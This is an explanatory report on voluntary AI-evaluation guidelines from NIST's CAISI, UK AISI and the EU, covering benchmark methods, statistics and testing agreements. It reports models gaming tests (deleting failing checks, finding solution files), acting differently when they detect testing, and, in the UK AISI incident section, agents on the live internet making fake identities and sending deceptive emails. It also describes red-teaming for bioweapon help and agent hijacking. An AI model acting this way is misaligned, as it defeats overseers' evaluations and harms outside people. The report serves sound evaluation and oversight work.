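# Voluntary government guidelines for evaluating AI models, and how they relate to binding law

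## What is a voluntary evaluation guideline, and how does it differ from law?

A voluntary evaluation guideline is a public body's published advice on how to test an artificial intelligence (AI) model, including which tests to choose, how to run them and how to report the results. Anyone may ignore it without penalty. A law on the same subject would specify who must test, give an authority the power to check compliance, and set fines or other sanctions for violations.

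The main source of such guidelines in the United States is the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an agency of the Department of Commerce. In the United Kingdom, it is the AI Security Institute (UK AISI). Both also test models, often ones that developers have agreed to share. By early December 2026, neither Congress nor Parliament had passed a law requiring developers to submit "frontier" models, the most capable of their time, to government testing. The European Union's AI Act, by contrast, places legal duties on the companies behind general-purpose models, and a voluntary code sets out one way to meet them.

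### Model evaluations

A model evaluation is a systematic test of what an AI model can do, how it behaves, or how well its safeguards work. Evaluators can run one at any stage, but much of the debate over government access concerns pre-deployment testing, which takes place before the developer releases the model.

The simplest form of evaluation is a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. MMLU, which academic researchers published in 2020, consists of nearly 16,000 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, from school mathematics to professional law. The score is the share of questions answered correctly, and because each question has four options, random guessing scores about 25%. A single score makes models easy to compare, but a benchmark becomes less useful as models improve. The leading models now answer so many MMLU questions correctly that their scores barely differ.

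In red teaming, people or programs try to make a model fail or misbehave, and they change their approach as they learn what it resists. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) describes four experts at UK AISI trying to trick a chatbot into giving instructions for a biological weapon. When the chatbot refused, they turned to a custom algorithm. Such an exercise tests whether safeguards hold against someone persistent and skilled.

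A dangerous-capability test measures whether a model could do something harmful, regardless of its safeguards. The AI Security Institute compared the hacking skills of two Chinese "open-weight" models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, with those of leading closed models. Anyone can download an open-weight model's weights, the learned numbers that make it work. The two models performed about as well as leading closed models released four to seven months earlier, a smaller gap than the six to ten months seen through most of 2025. Capability matters especially for open-weight models because anyone who downloads one can train away its refusals, and the developer cannot recall it.

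These tests don't determine how much danger is acceptable. An evaluator can report what share of hacking tasks a model completes, but whether that share should stop a release is a separate judgement, which a guideline on method can leave open. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, lists ten gaps in the UK's framework for AI safety and puts the lack of defined harms and risk thresholds first. It argues that decisions about acceptable risk must rest with a government accountable to Parliament.

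### From guideline to statute

Six kinds of instrument shape how developers evaluate their models. The table runs roughly from the least binding to the most.

| Instrument | Who writes it | Who may or must follow it | What happens to someone who does not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guideline | A public body such as NIST | Anyone who tests models | Nothing, unless a law, contract or court gives the guideline weight |
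| Voluntary commitment | Companies, often together with a government that asked for it | The companies that sign | Criticism, and in some cases a claim that the company misled the public |
| Testing agreement | A government body and a developer | The two parties | No penalty for declining to sign; a party that breaks signed terms faces whatever remedy they contain |
| Technical standard | Expert committees at a standards body | Any organisation that chooses to, or whose customers insist | No certificate, and perhaps no contract |
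| Code of practice (EU) | Independent experts, in a process that the European Commission's AI Office runs | Providers of general-purpose models that choose to sign | The provider must show in some other way that it complies with the AI Act |
| Statute | A legislature | Everyone within its scope | Fines, official orders or lawsuits |

According to NIST, a draft guideline on "uplift" is open for public comment until 22 February 2027. Uplift is how much a model adds to what a person could do without it. Evaluators, companies and critics can propose changes to the text. Once the guideline is final, evaluators can still use other methods without breaking any rule.

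A voluntary commitment at least names the companies that have agreed to it. At the end of September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI joined President Trump in signing the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, in which the companies promise internal controls and outside audits. Trump called it "morally binding", but officials announced no means of enforcing it (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). According to TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers* (2026), companies apparently may choose their own evaluators and need not publish the findings.

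Testing agreements are more specific, since they name the two parties and the access offered. Under the earliest American agreements, Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to give NIST access to their major new models before and after public release. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) noted that these agreements did not provide for public transparency about the testing and did not include every frontier developer. Since then, NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* (May 2026) has announced that Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI also signed, though developers can still decline to take part.

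A technical standard, such as the international standard ISO/IEC 42001 on how an organisation manages its AI systems, starts out as voluntary as a NIST guideline. It ranks higher in practice because an auditor can certify a company against it and a customer can write it into a contract. If the European Commission requests a standard and then cites it in the EU's Official Journal, it becomes a harmonised standard. A company that follows it gets a presumption of conformity, which means authorities must treat the company as complying with the law unless someone shows otherwise. The ranking in the table is therefore only approximate, because an ordinary standard ranks below the EU's code of practice but a harmonised standard gives a company firmer legal protection than signing the code does.

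Executive orders do not fit the ranking, because they bind officials. Executive Order 14409, of June 2026, requires US agencies to set up a review in which they can examine a new model for 30 days before its developer gives it to other trusted partners. Developers can decline to take part.

### The institutions and their powers

NIST is a non-regulatory agency, so it cannot fine an AI developer, order a test or stop a release. Its web page *Super intelligence* (2017, revised September 2026) describes its AI work as research, testing, and developing guidelines and standards.

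**CAISI**, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, is the part of NIST that deals with AI companies. It began as the US AI Safety Institute, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick re-established it under the new name in June 2025. A few days earlier, he had said of AI, "We're not going to regulate it," according to ETCentric's *Safety Institute Is Now Center for AI Standards and Innovation*. In September 2026 Trump ordered federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", and NIST now calls the body the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI.

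The duties of NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) include making voluntary agreements with developers and evaluating capabilities that may threaten national security, such as help with cyberattacks or with biological and chemical weapons. They do not include compelling anyone to cooperate. CAISI can evaluate models with public weights without the developer's cooperation, and in 2026 it assessed several Chinese models of this kind. It is also tasked with guarding American technology against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments, so it both writes advice on testing and opposes some of the laws that other countries might pass on the subject.

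**The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI)** was founded in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and renamed in February 2025. At the time of the renaming, a minister told the Commons that its staff focus on serious risks with security implications, including weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, and do not rule on free speech or bias (Parallel Parliament, 2025). The institute was part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology until July 2026, when the government broke up that department and announced the institute's transfer to the Cabinet Office (Cabinet Office, *Machinery of Government changes*, 2026). Officials use its findings to inform policy and guide their work with developers, according to the UK government's *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet*.

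Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) point out in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that the institute has no legal power to make a company share a model and depends on developers' goodwill. They also call it highly effective and credit its pre-deployment evaluations with finding dozens of vulnerabilities. In 2024, however, a committee of MPs found that the institute had been unable to get some developers' models for pre-deployment testing. Rowe reports in *MPs on AI* that the MPs proposed that the next government identify the developers that had refused. Two years later, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee said more broadly that voluntary cooperation guarantees neither early access to models nor disclosure of incidents. It also doesn't ensure that anyone will act when the government's testers think a model is less safe than its developer does.

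**The AI Office**, part of the European Commission, supervises general-purpose models under the AI Act and has powers that the American and British bodies lack. It can demand documents from a provider and evaluate a model itself. The Commission can order a provider to reduce a risk and can fine it up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

### Timeline, 2023 to 2026

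- **July 2023:** Seven US companies make voluntary safety commitments at the White House's request. Later signatories bring the number to 16.
- **November 2023:** The UK sets up its AI Safety Institute, and the US announces one of its own.
- **May 2024:** Sixteen companies from several countries sign the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul.
- **August 2024:** The US institute signs its first testing agreements, with Anthropic and OpenAI.
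- **February to June 2025:** Both governments drop "Safety" from their institutes' names.
- **August 2025:** The AI Act's duties for general-purpose models begin to apply, a few weeks after the EU's code of practice appears. The Commission's enforcement powers over those duties follow a year later.
- **September 2025:** California enacts the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which obliges large developers to publish how they assess and limit severe risks.
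- **June 2026:** Trump signs Executive Order 14409.
- **September 2026:** Six US companies sign the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities.
- **December 2026:** Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI are among the signatories of the Dumfries House Principles, ten principles for responsible development. The Ditchley Foundation, a nonprofit, drafted them after King Charles III invited developers to a meeting in Scotland, according to LaCasse, in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*.

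### Binding in form, binding in effect, and actually followed

A text can be binding in three senses, and much disagreement about voluntary guidelines comes from confusing them. A text is binding in form if it imposes legal duties by itself, as the AI Act does and a NIST guideline does not.

A text that imposes no duty of its own is still binding in effect if something outside it creates serious consequences for ignoring it. For example, NIST published its Cybersecurity Framework as voluntary advice in 2014, and a 2017 presidential order required federal agencies to use it. Purchasing can have a similar effect. CAISI has an agreement with the General Services Administration, which buys goods and services for the US government, to support evaluating AI models during procurement. A developer with no legal duty to accept a test may accept one to win such a large customer.

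A text's legal status does not show whether companies follow it. Drivers break speed limits, and many firms meet technical standards that no law requires. When the White House announced its voluntary commitments in 2023, Tim Fist of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, warned in the center's annotated copy (CNAS, 2023) that doing something "on paper" is very different from doing it well enough to reduce the risk. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) gave the 16 signatories an average score of 52%. They could count only what companies had disclosed, so a low score may mean that a company broke its promise or that it kept it without publishing evidence.

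## How are the guidelines written, and what do they tell evaluators to do?

CAISI publishes much of its advice on testing in a numbered series. NIST AI 800-2, *Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations of Language Models*, covers benchmarks that software runs and scores. The document, still a draft, is an example of how the centre turns its own testing work into public advice.

### From CAISI's own tests to a public draft

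CAISI started the guidelines from its staff's existing evaluation work. Slides that NIST (2026) prepared for an advisory committee in March describe CAISI's automated tests of software engineering, reasoning and mathematics, along with its national security evaluations. CAISI also tests how easily attackers can take over AI agents, which are models that use tools and carry out tasks in many steps. For these tests, it built an imitation office software suite and used language models to fill it with thousands of realistic files. Its researchers separately documented agents cheating on standard tests.

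NIST also wrote the draft in response to America's AI Action Plan, which the White House published in July 2025. The plan names NIST in more than 25 recommended actions. One is to publish guidelines that help federal agencies run their own AI evaluations, and the slides list 800-2 under that action.

CAISI released the draft on 30 January 2026 and took comments until 31 March. According to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, the draft is mainly for technical staff at organisations that develop, deploy or independently test AI systems. CAISI asked commenters what was missing or wrong, and which practices were established and which were still emerging. It also wanted to hear from people who only read evaluation reports, such as procurement specialists.

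CAISI did not plan to publish the replies, though it warned that they might become public. In 2024, by contrast, NIST posted the comments on a draft plan for AI standards under the names of the people and organisations that sent them. For 800-2, outsiders have to rely on letters that commenters released themselves. These include letters from a group of researchers at Princeton University, the National Fair Housing Alliance with 17 other civil rights and civil society groups, and The Box Commons, a small organisation interested in certifying AI agents. These three letters are unlikely to be a fair sample of the replies.

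CAISI appears not to have finished the document by early December 2026. NIST's list of CAISI news shows no final version, though the list is incomplete. A guide published in July by an international network of government testing bodies still cites the January draft. Without a revised text or the full set of comments, nobody outside NIST can tell whether any suggestion changed the draft.

### Deciding what to measure

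The draft contains nine practices in three parts, which follow the order of an evaluator's work. The first two are defining the objective (Practice 1.1) and choosing benchmarks that serve it (Practice 1.2).

Suppose an evaluator wants to know how well a model answers graduate-level science questions. The evaluator first writes down the purpose of the evaluation, because comparing two products calls for a different test from assessing a risk of misuse, and then defines the ability precisely enough to test. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), the July guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, builds on 800-2 and adapts it for independent evaluators. It advises them to state what their definition leaves out and to measure component skills separately, because a low score in "science" might otherwise reflect weak arithmetic.

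The objective also determines which kind of performance matters. A company choosing a tool for routine work can look at average performance. Someone assessing the risk of a cyberattack needs to know the most a model can do, and someone putting an agent in charge of payments needs to know how badly it can fail.

The evaluator picks a benchmark only after that. One candidate for the science example is GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 difficult multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. The evaluator reads a sample of the questions, checks how others built and validated the test, and considers whether choosing among four answers resembles the way people will use the model. A benchmark such as MMLU would be a poor choice because the leading models barely differ on it. Contamination is also a risk, since a model whose training data included the questions may score higher than it would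 on new ones. Benchmark developers can reduce that risk by keeping questions or answers private.

The National Fair Housing Alliance's *Comment Letter on NIST Draft Guidance on Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026) describes an evaluation of whether language models steer homebuyers toward different houses depending on their race. The signatories concluded that the highest-stakes decisions are about what to measure, and that an evaluator could carry out every other step well and still miss discrimination. They asked CAISI to recommend two kinds of test for models used in fields such as housing, lending and employment. A test for disparate treatment checks whether a model responds differently to people who differ only in a protected characteristic such as race. A test for disparate impact checks whether outcomes are worse for one group even when the model applies the same rule to everyone.

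A general guide to method cannot list every harm evaluators should look for, but the signatories' request concerns only fields where civil rights law already applies. Evaluators who follow the network's advice but do not test for discrimination would at least have to disclose that they had not.

### Running the test

Four practices cover the test itself: designing the protocol, writing the code, running the evaluation while tracking results, and finding errors. The protocol is the full procedure, including the prompt wording, model settings and scoring rule.

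Under CAISI's principles, a protocol should produce results that are comparable between models, resemble real use and stay within budget. These aims can conflict. Giving every model the same prompt makes results easier to compare, but a prompt that suits one model may work badly for another and make it look weaker than it is. Under the network's guide, scoring stays identical in all cases, but prompts may differ when the aim is to find out what each model can do.

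Searching for the prompts and settings that bring out a model's abilities creates a problem of its own. An evaluator who tries 20 prompts on the same questions and reports the best result has partly measured luck. UK AISI's published method, which the network adopted, is to split the questions into three separate sets:

- a handful of questions, perhaps two to five, for trying things out by hand
- 70–80% of the questions for tuning prompts and settings
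- 20–30% for the final result, which the evaluator does not look at during tuning

The percentages are a rule of thumb. The network says that one of the most common and consequential mistakes in this work is tuning on the same questions that are used to report results.

Evaluators should record settings that a headline score rarely shows, such as how much "reasoning" the model does before it answers and how many attempts it gets. If a model solves a task 30% of the time, and an evaluator counts success whenever any of five independent attempts works, the score rises to 83%. Both figures are correct, but they measure different things. Evaluators should also record which company hosts the model, because hosts can run the same model with different limits or in a compressed form. The Box Commons' *Comment on NIST AI 800-2* (2026) praises the draft for covering agents' budgets for time, computing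 and money, and rules for when an open-ended task should stop.

A program can mark multiple-choice answers, but evaluators often use a second language model to grade longer ones. The network advises checking a representative sample of those grades against human judgements. In the housing evaluation, manual checks found invented answers and faulty prompt templates that the automated scoring had missed. The National Fair Housing Alliance also warned that a company may withdraw the model that does the grading, which would break the procedure.

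An evaluator then starts with a small run, keeps complete logs, and reads transcripts before trusting the overall scores. Some models reach a high score without solving the task, for example by looking up answers online, deleting a check that their code fails, or finding a solution file left in the test environment. Evaluators can cut off internet access, isolate the environment, and use software to scan transcripts for cheating. Models that behave differently when they detect a test are harder to deal with. A model may write in its reasoning that it could be in a test, but the absence of such a statement does not show that it was unaware, and the network lists measuring this unstated awareness as an open research problem.

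Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) objects that the draft treats running each question several times mainly as a trade-off between cost and uncertainty, and argues that repeated runs should be a basic requirement. The Princeton researchers had evaluated 14 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic in more than 500 benchmark runs, with five runs per task. They found that the same agent often succeeded at a task in some runs and failed in others under identical conditions. Accuracy rose steadily in models released between early 2024 and late 2025, but overall reliability improved only marginally. The researchers call these findings preliminary because they used few benchmarks. The findings still matter to anyone who plans to let an agent work unsupervised, since a single run cannot reveal inconsistency.

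### Reporting the result

The last three practices cover statistical analysis, sharing details and making claims that the evidence supports. CAISI suggests that evaluators consider publishing results for individual questions as well as totals, and describes releasing transcripts as an emerging practice.

A company might announce that its model "scores 80% on graduate-level science". An evaluator who followed the guideline would report the model version, benchmark, prompt, settings and number of runs, so that another team could repeat the test. The evaluator would also give a margin of error and explain that the result concerns multiple-choice questions and does not show that the model can do a scientist's job.

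The margin of error depends on what the 80% is meant to describe. NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* summarises a February 2026 companion report, NIST AI 800-3, which distinguishes two quantities. "Benchmark accuracy" is how well a model does on the fixed set of questions in the test. "Generalized accuracy" is how well it would do on the wider class of similar questions of which the test is a sample.

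Suppose an evaluator asks a model each of the 198 questions five times, with settings chosen in advance using other material. The model always answers half the questions correctly and gets each of the others right 60% of the time. Its score is the average of 100% and 60%, which is 80%.

For benchmark accuracy, the only source of chance is the model's inconsistency. The 99 questions it always gets right add no uncertainty. On each of the other 99, one answer has a variance of 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24, and averaging five answers reduces this to 0.048. The variance of the whole score is 99 × 0.048 ÷ 198², or about 0.00012. Its square root is the standard error, 0.011 or 1.1 percentage points, which measures how much the score would typically vary if the evaluator repeated the test.

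For generalized accuracy, the evaluator must also account for the choice of test questions, since another 198 might have included more hard ones. The model's success rate is 1 on half the questions and 0.6 on the rest, which gives a variance of 0.04 between questions. Inconsistency adds an average of 0.024 per question. Dividing the total of 0.064 by 198 and taking the square root gives a standard error of 0.018, or 1.8 percentage points.

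The same calculation for other numbers of runs gives these standard errors:

| Runs of each question | Fixed test | Wider class of questions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5 points | 2.8 points |
| 5 | 1.1 points | 1.8 points |
| Unlimited | 0 | 1.4 points |

Enough repetition would eliminate the uncertainty about the fixed test, but reducing the uncertainty about the wider class below 1.4 points would require more questions.

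The difference can change a decision. With five runs, the 95% confidence interval is about 77.8% to 82.2% for the fixed test and 76.5% to 83.5% for the wider class. The second interval is the relevant one for a buyer who needs at least 77% on questions of this kind, but a buyer who saw only the first might feel safe. If the evaluator had split the questions, using most for tuning and keeping only 50 for the final result, the standard error for the wider class would have doubled to 3.6 points.

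NIST tested its approach on results from 22 leading models on the benchmarks GPQA-Diamond, BIG-Bench Hard and Global-MMLU Lite. On GPQA-Diamond, some pairs of models differed significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy, so one model might rank above another on this test without good evidence that it is better at such questions in general. NIST also found that a common shortcut, dividing the standard deviation of the results by the square root of the number of questions, gives valid margins of error for generalized accuracy but overstates the uncertainty in benchmark accuracy.

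The report also proposes using a generalized linear mixed model, a method long used in other fields but rarely in AI evaluation. In a simple version, each AI model has an ability and each question has a difficulty. If *p* is the chance of a correct answer, log(*p* ÷ (1 − *p*)) = ability − difficulty. The evaluator estimates the abilities and difficulties together from all the results, treating the difficulties as a sample from a wider range. In NIST's tests, this method gave similar scores to simple averaging, with narrower margins of error for generalized accuracy.

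The estimates also showed that chemistry questions in GPQA-Diamond were especially hard for the 22 models. The question writers' difficulty ratings were only weakly related to how hard the questions were for the models, so either people and models struggle with different questions or the ratings are inaccurate. In BIG-Bench Hard, a set of models averaged roughly 83% both on word problems about small tables and on judging whether arguments were logically valid, but their answers varied more between attempts at the same logic question than between attempts at the same table question. The Princeton researchers want evaluators to report this kind of difference, because users can plan around failures that always occur on the same tasks.

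These methods assume that the questions resemble a fair sample of the wider class, because generalized accuracy has no clear meaning otherwise. No formula can guarantee that resemblance, and benchmark developers seldom draw questions at random. The mixed model makes further assumptions, some of which evaluators can check against the data. Neither approach corrects for contamination or for a benchmark that measures the wrong thing.

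### Guidance on other risks and stages

Benchmarks cover only part of what developers need to assess. NIST AI 800-1 advises developers of powerful general-purpose models on managing the risk of misuse, in which someone deliberately uses a model to cause harm. It has a different audience from 800-2. The US AI Safety Institute (now CAISI) issued a second draft in January 2025, with comments due by 15 March, according to NIST's *Guidelines* (2024).

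NIST AI 800-4, *Challenges to the monitoring of deployed AI systems*, from March 2026, covers monitoring after release. It draws on workshops with practitioners and a review of published research, and it describes current practice and unsolved problems more than it gives instructions. The Box Commons would like 800-2 to include more on the related questions of how often evaluators should repeat a test and which changes to a model should prompt a new one.

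The AI Risk Management Framework, which NIST published in 2023, is broader than any of these. It is for any organisation that builds or uses AI and divides the work into four functions. "Govern" means setting policies and deciding who is responsible. "Map" means identifying how a system will be used and whom it could affect. "Measure" covers testing, and "Manage" covers deciding what to do about the risks found. The framework also lists the characteristics of trustworthy AI, including safety, security, privacy, transparency and the management of harmful bias. It treats being "valid and reliable" as the foundation for the rest. It sets no pass marks, so two organisations can both follow it and accept very different risks.

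The Action Plan directed NIST to remove the framework's references to misinformation, diversity, equity and inclusion, and climate change. In March 2026 NIST still listed the revised framework as future work. NIST's online collection of metrics, whose wording reflects the government's switch to the term "super intelligence" in September, still organises testing methods around the framework's existing characteristics. Deleting the references could change which risks an organisation looks for, though not how it calculates a margin of error. Some state laws also refer to the framework.

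NIST has also begun to move beyond standard benchmarks. NIST's *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026) announced a draft open for comment until 6 October. TEVV stands for test, evaluation, verification and validation. The American National Standards Institute's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) describes the framework as a four-stage method for organisations to design their own assessments instead of relying on one-size-fits-all tests. In November, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) announced the draft guideline on uplift. When CAISI released 800-2, it had said that it expected to cover further types of evaluation.

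UK AISI publishes its methods in a more piecemeal way, through research posts, joint papers and software. Besides the data-splitting method, its guidance covers writing detailed marking schemes for long tasks, and it has written with CAISI on how to analyse transcripts. Its free software, Inspect, sends questions to models, handles errors, records the results and comes with many public benchmarks. The AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) reports that the institute showed other governments a new Engineering Playbook in July 2026. Software can spread a practice faster than a document, because evaluators who install Inspect get its logging without having to read guidance on it.

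The international network that wrote the July guide has ten members, including the United States, the United Kingdom, the European Union, Japan and Kenya. Until recently it was called the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. Members met companies and technical organisations in San Diego in December 2025, and on 13 February 2026 the network published a list of agreed practices and open questions on automated evaluation. NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) calls the consensus preliminary and notes that it reflects much of CAISI's own work, including 800-2.

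In the July guide, members agree that evaluators should define the ability before testing it, keep tuning questions separate, check automated graders against human graders, and report uncertainty. They have not settled whether a cheaper version of an evaluation counts as good practice, or which steps an evaluator with little money should prioritize. The guide does not cover red teaming, uplift studies, tests of how a model is inclined to behave, or how to interpret results. Governments have therefore agreed on much of the technique for a fairly narrow class of tests, but on very little about when a result should cause concern.

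### Are the methods ready, and who shapes them?

A common worry is that this guidance comes too early. Official advice can make provisional methods look settled, and buyers or regulators may keep demanding them after researchers have found better ones. The Software & Information Industry Association (SIIA) raised a version of this objection to the first draft of 800-1. It wanted the government to label practices "aspirational" where technical guidance for carrying them out was lacking. NIST recognises the problem in its outline for a possible testing standard, noting that some characteristics may be "testable in theory but infeasible to address in practice".

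Flaws in the benchmarks make the worry more credible. The Princeton researchers found grading errors in τ-bench, a test of customer service agents. An agent that confidently gave a right answer could look overconfident because the answer key was wrong. When the researchers used only tasks they had verified, almost all the agents scored better on measures of how well they predict their own success. The Box Commons expects insurers and certification bodies to rely on such results, and such errors would then cost money.

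The main reply is that evaluators will publish scores whether or not official guidance exists. CAISI can also revise a voluntary document more easily than Congress can amend a statute, and the draft marks some practices as emerging. The objection applies less to keeping separate data for the final result, recording settings and stating uncertainty, which are long established in experimental science. Grading by language model and testing for hidden awareness are much newer, so a regulator would have more reason to hesitate before requiring a particular version of them.

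Industry influence is harder to assess. CAISI says the draft reflects its experience evaluating models with leading American AI organisations, and it needs their cooperation to see unreleased models. In March, its list of planned work included guidelines to help developers prevent distillation, in which a rival trains its own model on the outputs of a developer's model. Preventing distillation may serve national security, but it also protects the companies' products.

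Trade groups have been active in a related project on the security of AI agents. Cybersecurity Dive reported more than 930 comments on the docket, while NIST's slides show about 400. The Technology Policy Institute (2026) reviewed the filings and found that trade associations favoured voluntary, risk-based guidance that does not prescribe particular methods. One of them, the App Association, warned against assuming that every company has as much computing capacity as the largest firms, because that assumption could shut out small developers.

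Supporters of consultation can point out that developers know their systems best and that critics may also comment. This defence would be stronger if CAISI published the comments on 800-2. Little in the draft obviously favours developers, and following its advice on contamination, transcripts and results for individual questions would make inflated scores easier to expose.

Political influence is more visible. The Action Plan listed subjects for NIST to remove from the risk framework and called for research into whether Chinese models repeat Communist Party talking points. Since then CAISI has moved closer to the White House. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that the administration planned to transfer three of the centre's senior officials there. In November ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press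 story, cited two former officials who said the centre's officials had been asked to report informally to a White House office. The centre had no permanent director and had stopped publishing its research on the safety of particular systems.

Critics quoted in the story fear that officials could alter or mute findings to suit the technology industry. Others think access to the president could bring the centre more prominence and money. It receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. Under its new name, the centre has continued to work on guidelines, publishing the uplift draft and practices for handling incidents during training and evaluation.

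So far there is more evidence of political pressure on the choice of subjects than on the methods of measurement. The Princeton researchers wanted substantial additions to 800-2 but called its structure well designed. Governments with quite different politics have endorsed many of the same practices, though their agreement is not fully independent evidence, because CAISI helped write the shared positions and uses the network to promote American interests.

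## What happens when a developer gives a government its model to test?

A government needs the developer's cooperation to test a closed model before its release, and testing agreements set the terms. The testers report their findings to the developer, which decides what to fix and when to release the model.

### The terms of access

OpenAI and Anthropic signed the first American agreements in August 2024 with the US AI Safety Institute, now CAISI. The institute was to receive major new models before and after release. It also planned to suggest safety improvements and work with the companies on ways to measure and reduce risks. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed agreements in May 2026. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) called this a sharp change for a White House that had put rapid innovation first.

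When NIST announced the May agreements, it said CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of models that were not yet public. It also said developers often supplied versions with weaker safeguards or none. Testers want such versions because a model that refuses to help with a cyberattack may still be able to, and someone may later find a way around the refusals. Specialists from other agencies can take part, and some testing can be done in classified settings.

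A developer can release its model before the testers finish, or after they find something alarming, because neither CAISI nor UK AISI has the legal power to stop it. The public descriptions of the agreements mention no minimum length for a test. The 30-day review under Executive Order 14409 is also voluntary, and the White House finalised a framework for it in August without releasing the text, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

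The developer sees the results, and other agencies may too, but the public sees only what the testers or the company choose to publish. Basic information about the agreements has also become harder to find. Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House committee on China, cited reports that CAISI had removed documentation about its testing agreements. NIST's list of CAISI news has no entry for the agreements signed in May.

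British arrangements are similar. The government has signed memoranda of understanding with Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, which describe plans to cooperate but create no legal duties. In late 2024, UK AISI and its American counterpart jointly tested OpenAI's o1 and an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before release, and published reports on both.

### Weaknesses that developers fixed

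The best-documented fix concerns ChatGPT Agent, a product that can browse the web and operate a computer for its user. OpenAI gave CAISI early access in July 2025, the month of the launch, so that its staff could learn how the system worked. They continued testing after the release and found two security flaws that, under certain conditions, would have let an attacker take control of the agent's computer and impersonate the user on websites where the user had logged in. CAISI's demonstration attack succeeded about half the time. OpenAI said in September that it had fixed the flaws within one business day of hearing about them.

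UK AISI's work with OpenAI lasted longer. From May 2025, its testers examined the safeguards meant to stop people using ChatGPT Agent, and later GPT-5, to develop biological weapons. OpenAI gave them prototypes of the safeguards, versions of the models without the usual refusals, and its internal safety policies. The testers sent more than a dozen reports of weaknesses. OpenAI responded to some by changing its software and to others by enforcing its rules more strictly or retraining its classifiers, the programs that screen conversations for dangerous content.

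Anthropic let both institutes test successive versions of the classifiers that protect its Claude models, including Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. The institutes found several weaknesses, which Anthropic described in general terms in September 2025. One was serious enough that the company redesigned the structure of its safeguards instead of patching the individual flaw. Anthropic concluded that repeated testing over months finds complex problems that a single check before release could miss.

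These accounts come mainly from the developers, which had an interest in showing that cooperation works. They are still good evidence of influence, because the companies admitted to specific flaws in their own products. But all three cases involved problems that the developer wanted to solve anyway. A company gains nothing from letting criminals take over its customers' accounts, and a repair that takes a day is a small burden.

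It is harder to show that government testing influenced a developer when the problem is what the model can do and the remedy is to delay its release or limit who can use it. None of the three cases involved a delay. Anthropic did at first withhold its Mythos model from the public and gave it to a limited group of organisations to look for security vulnerabilities, but Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* presents that as the company's own decision.

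### When a British test reached real targets

Giving testers a model without its usual safeguards creates risks. eSecurity Planet's *UK AI tests found 19 unauthorized agent actions* (2026) reports that UK AISI was testing whether AI agents could solve a cybersecurity challenge between 25 and 28 July 2026. In 10 of 122 runs, which used several models, agents took unauthorised action on the live internet against real people and organisations.

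The UK AI Security Institute counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Agents created fake identities on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, tried to manipulate people who maintain software there, and sent deceptive emails. The institute traced the 19 actions to a few connected behaviours, so they were not separate incidents (Nolan, 2026, *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*).

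UK AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access, so they had not escaped from a sealed environment. It had also switched off the developers' classifiers for detecting misuse. Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, was surprised that the institute had not isolated the agents from the open internet. Given that set-up, he found their attacks on real targets "entirely unsurprising".

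Willison's criticism of the test design is fair, but the design does not fully explain the agents' behaviour. The institute found no action of this kind in 112 of the 122 runs, and its researchers still do not fully understand why some agents moved from the test environment to real systems.

UK AISI declared a security incident and contained it within about an hour of discovering it, though the agents had already been active for some time. The institute knew of no real-world harm, according to Out-Law's *UK security body confirms 'unprompted' cyber attacks by AI agents*. It is now building network controls and a real-time system for monitoring agents, so staff can catch such behaviour earlier.

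Private testers have had similar problems. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports that a second independent tester disclosed further cases on the same day as UK AISI. That week Meta also disclosed that one of its models had broken into another company's systems. Irregular, a company running a cybersecurity test of the model, had mistakenly given it internet access. A developer that hands over a model with its safeguards off therefore depends on the tester's security, whether the tester is a government or a company.

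### Tests that need no agreement

Most of CAISI's recent public assessments cover Chinese open-weight models, which it can test without the developer's permission. In April 2026 it tested DeepSeek V4 Pro and found it the most capable Chinese model it had assessed. The model was about eight months behind the leading American ones, according to Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*.

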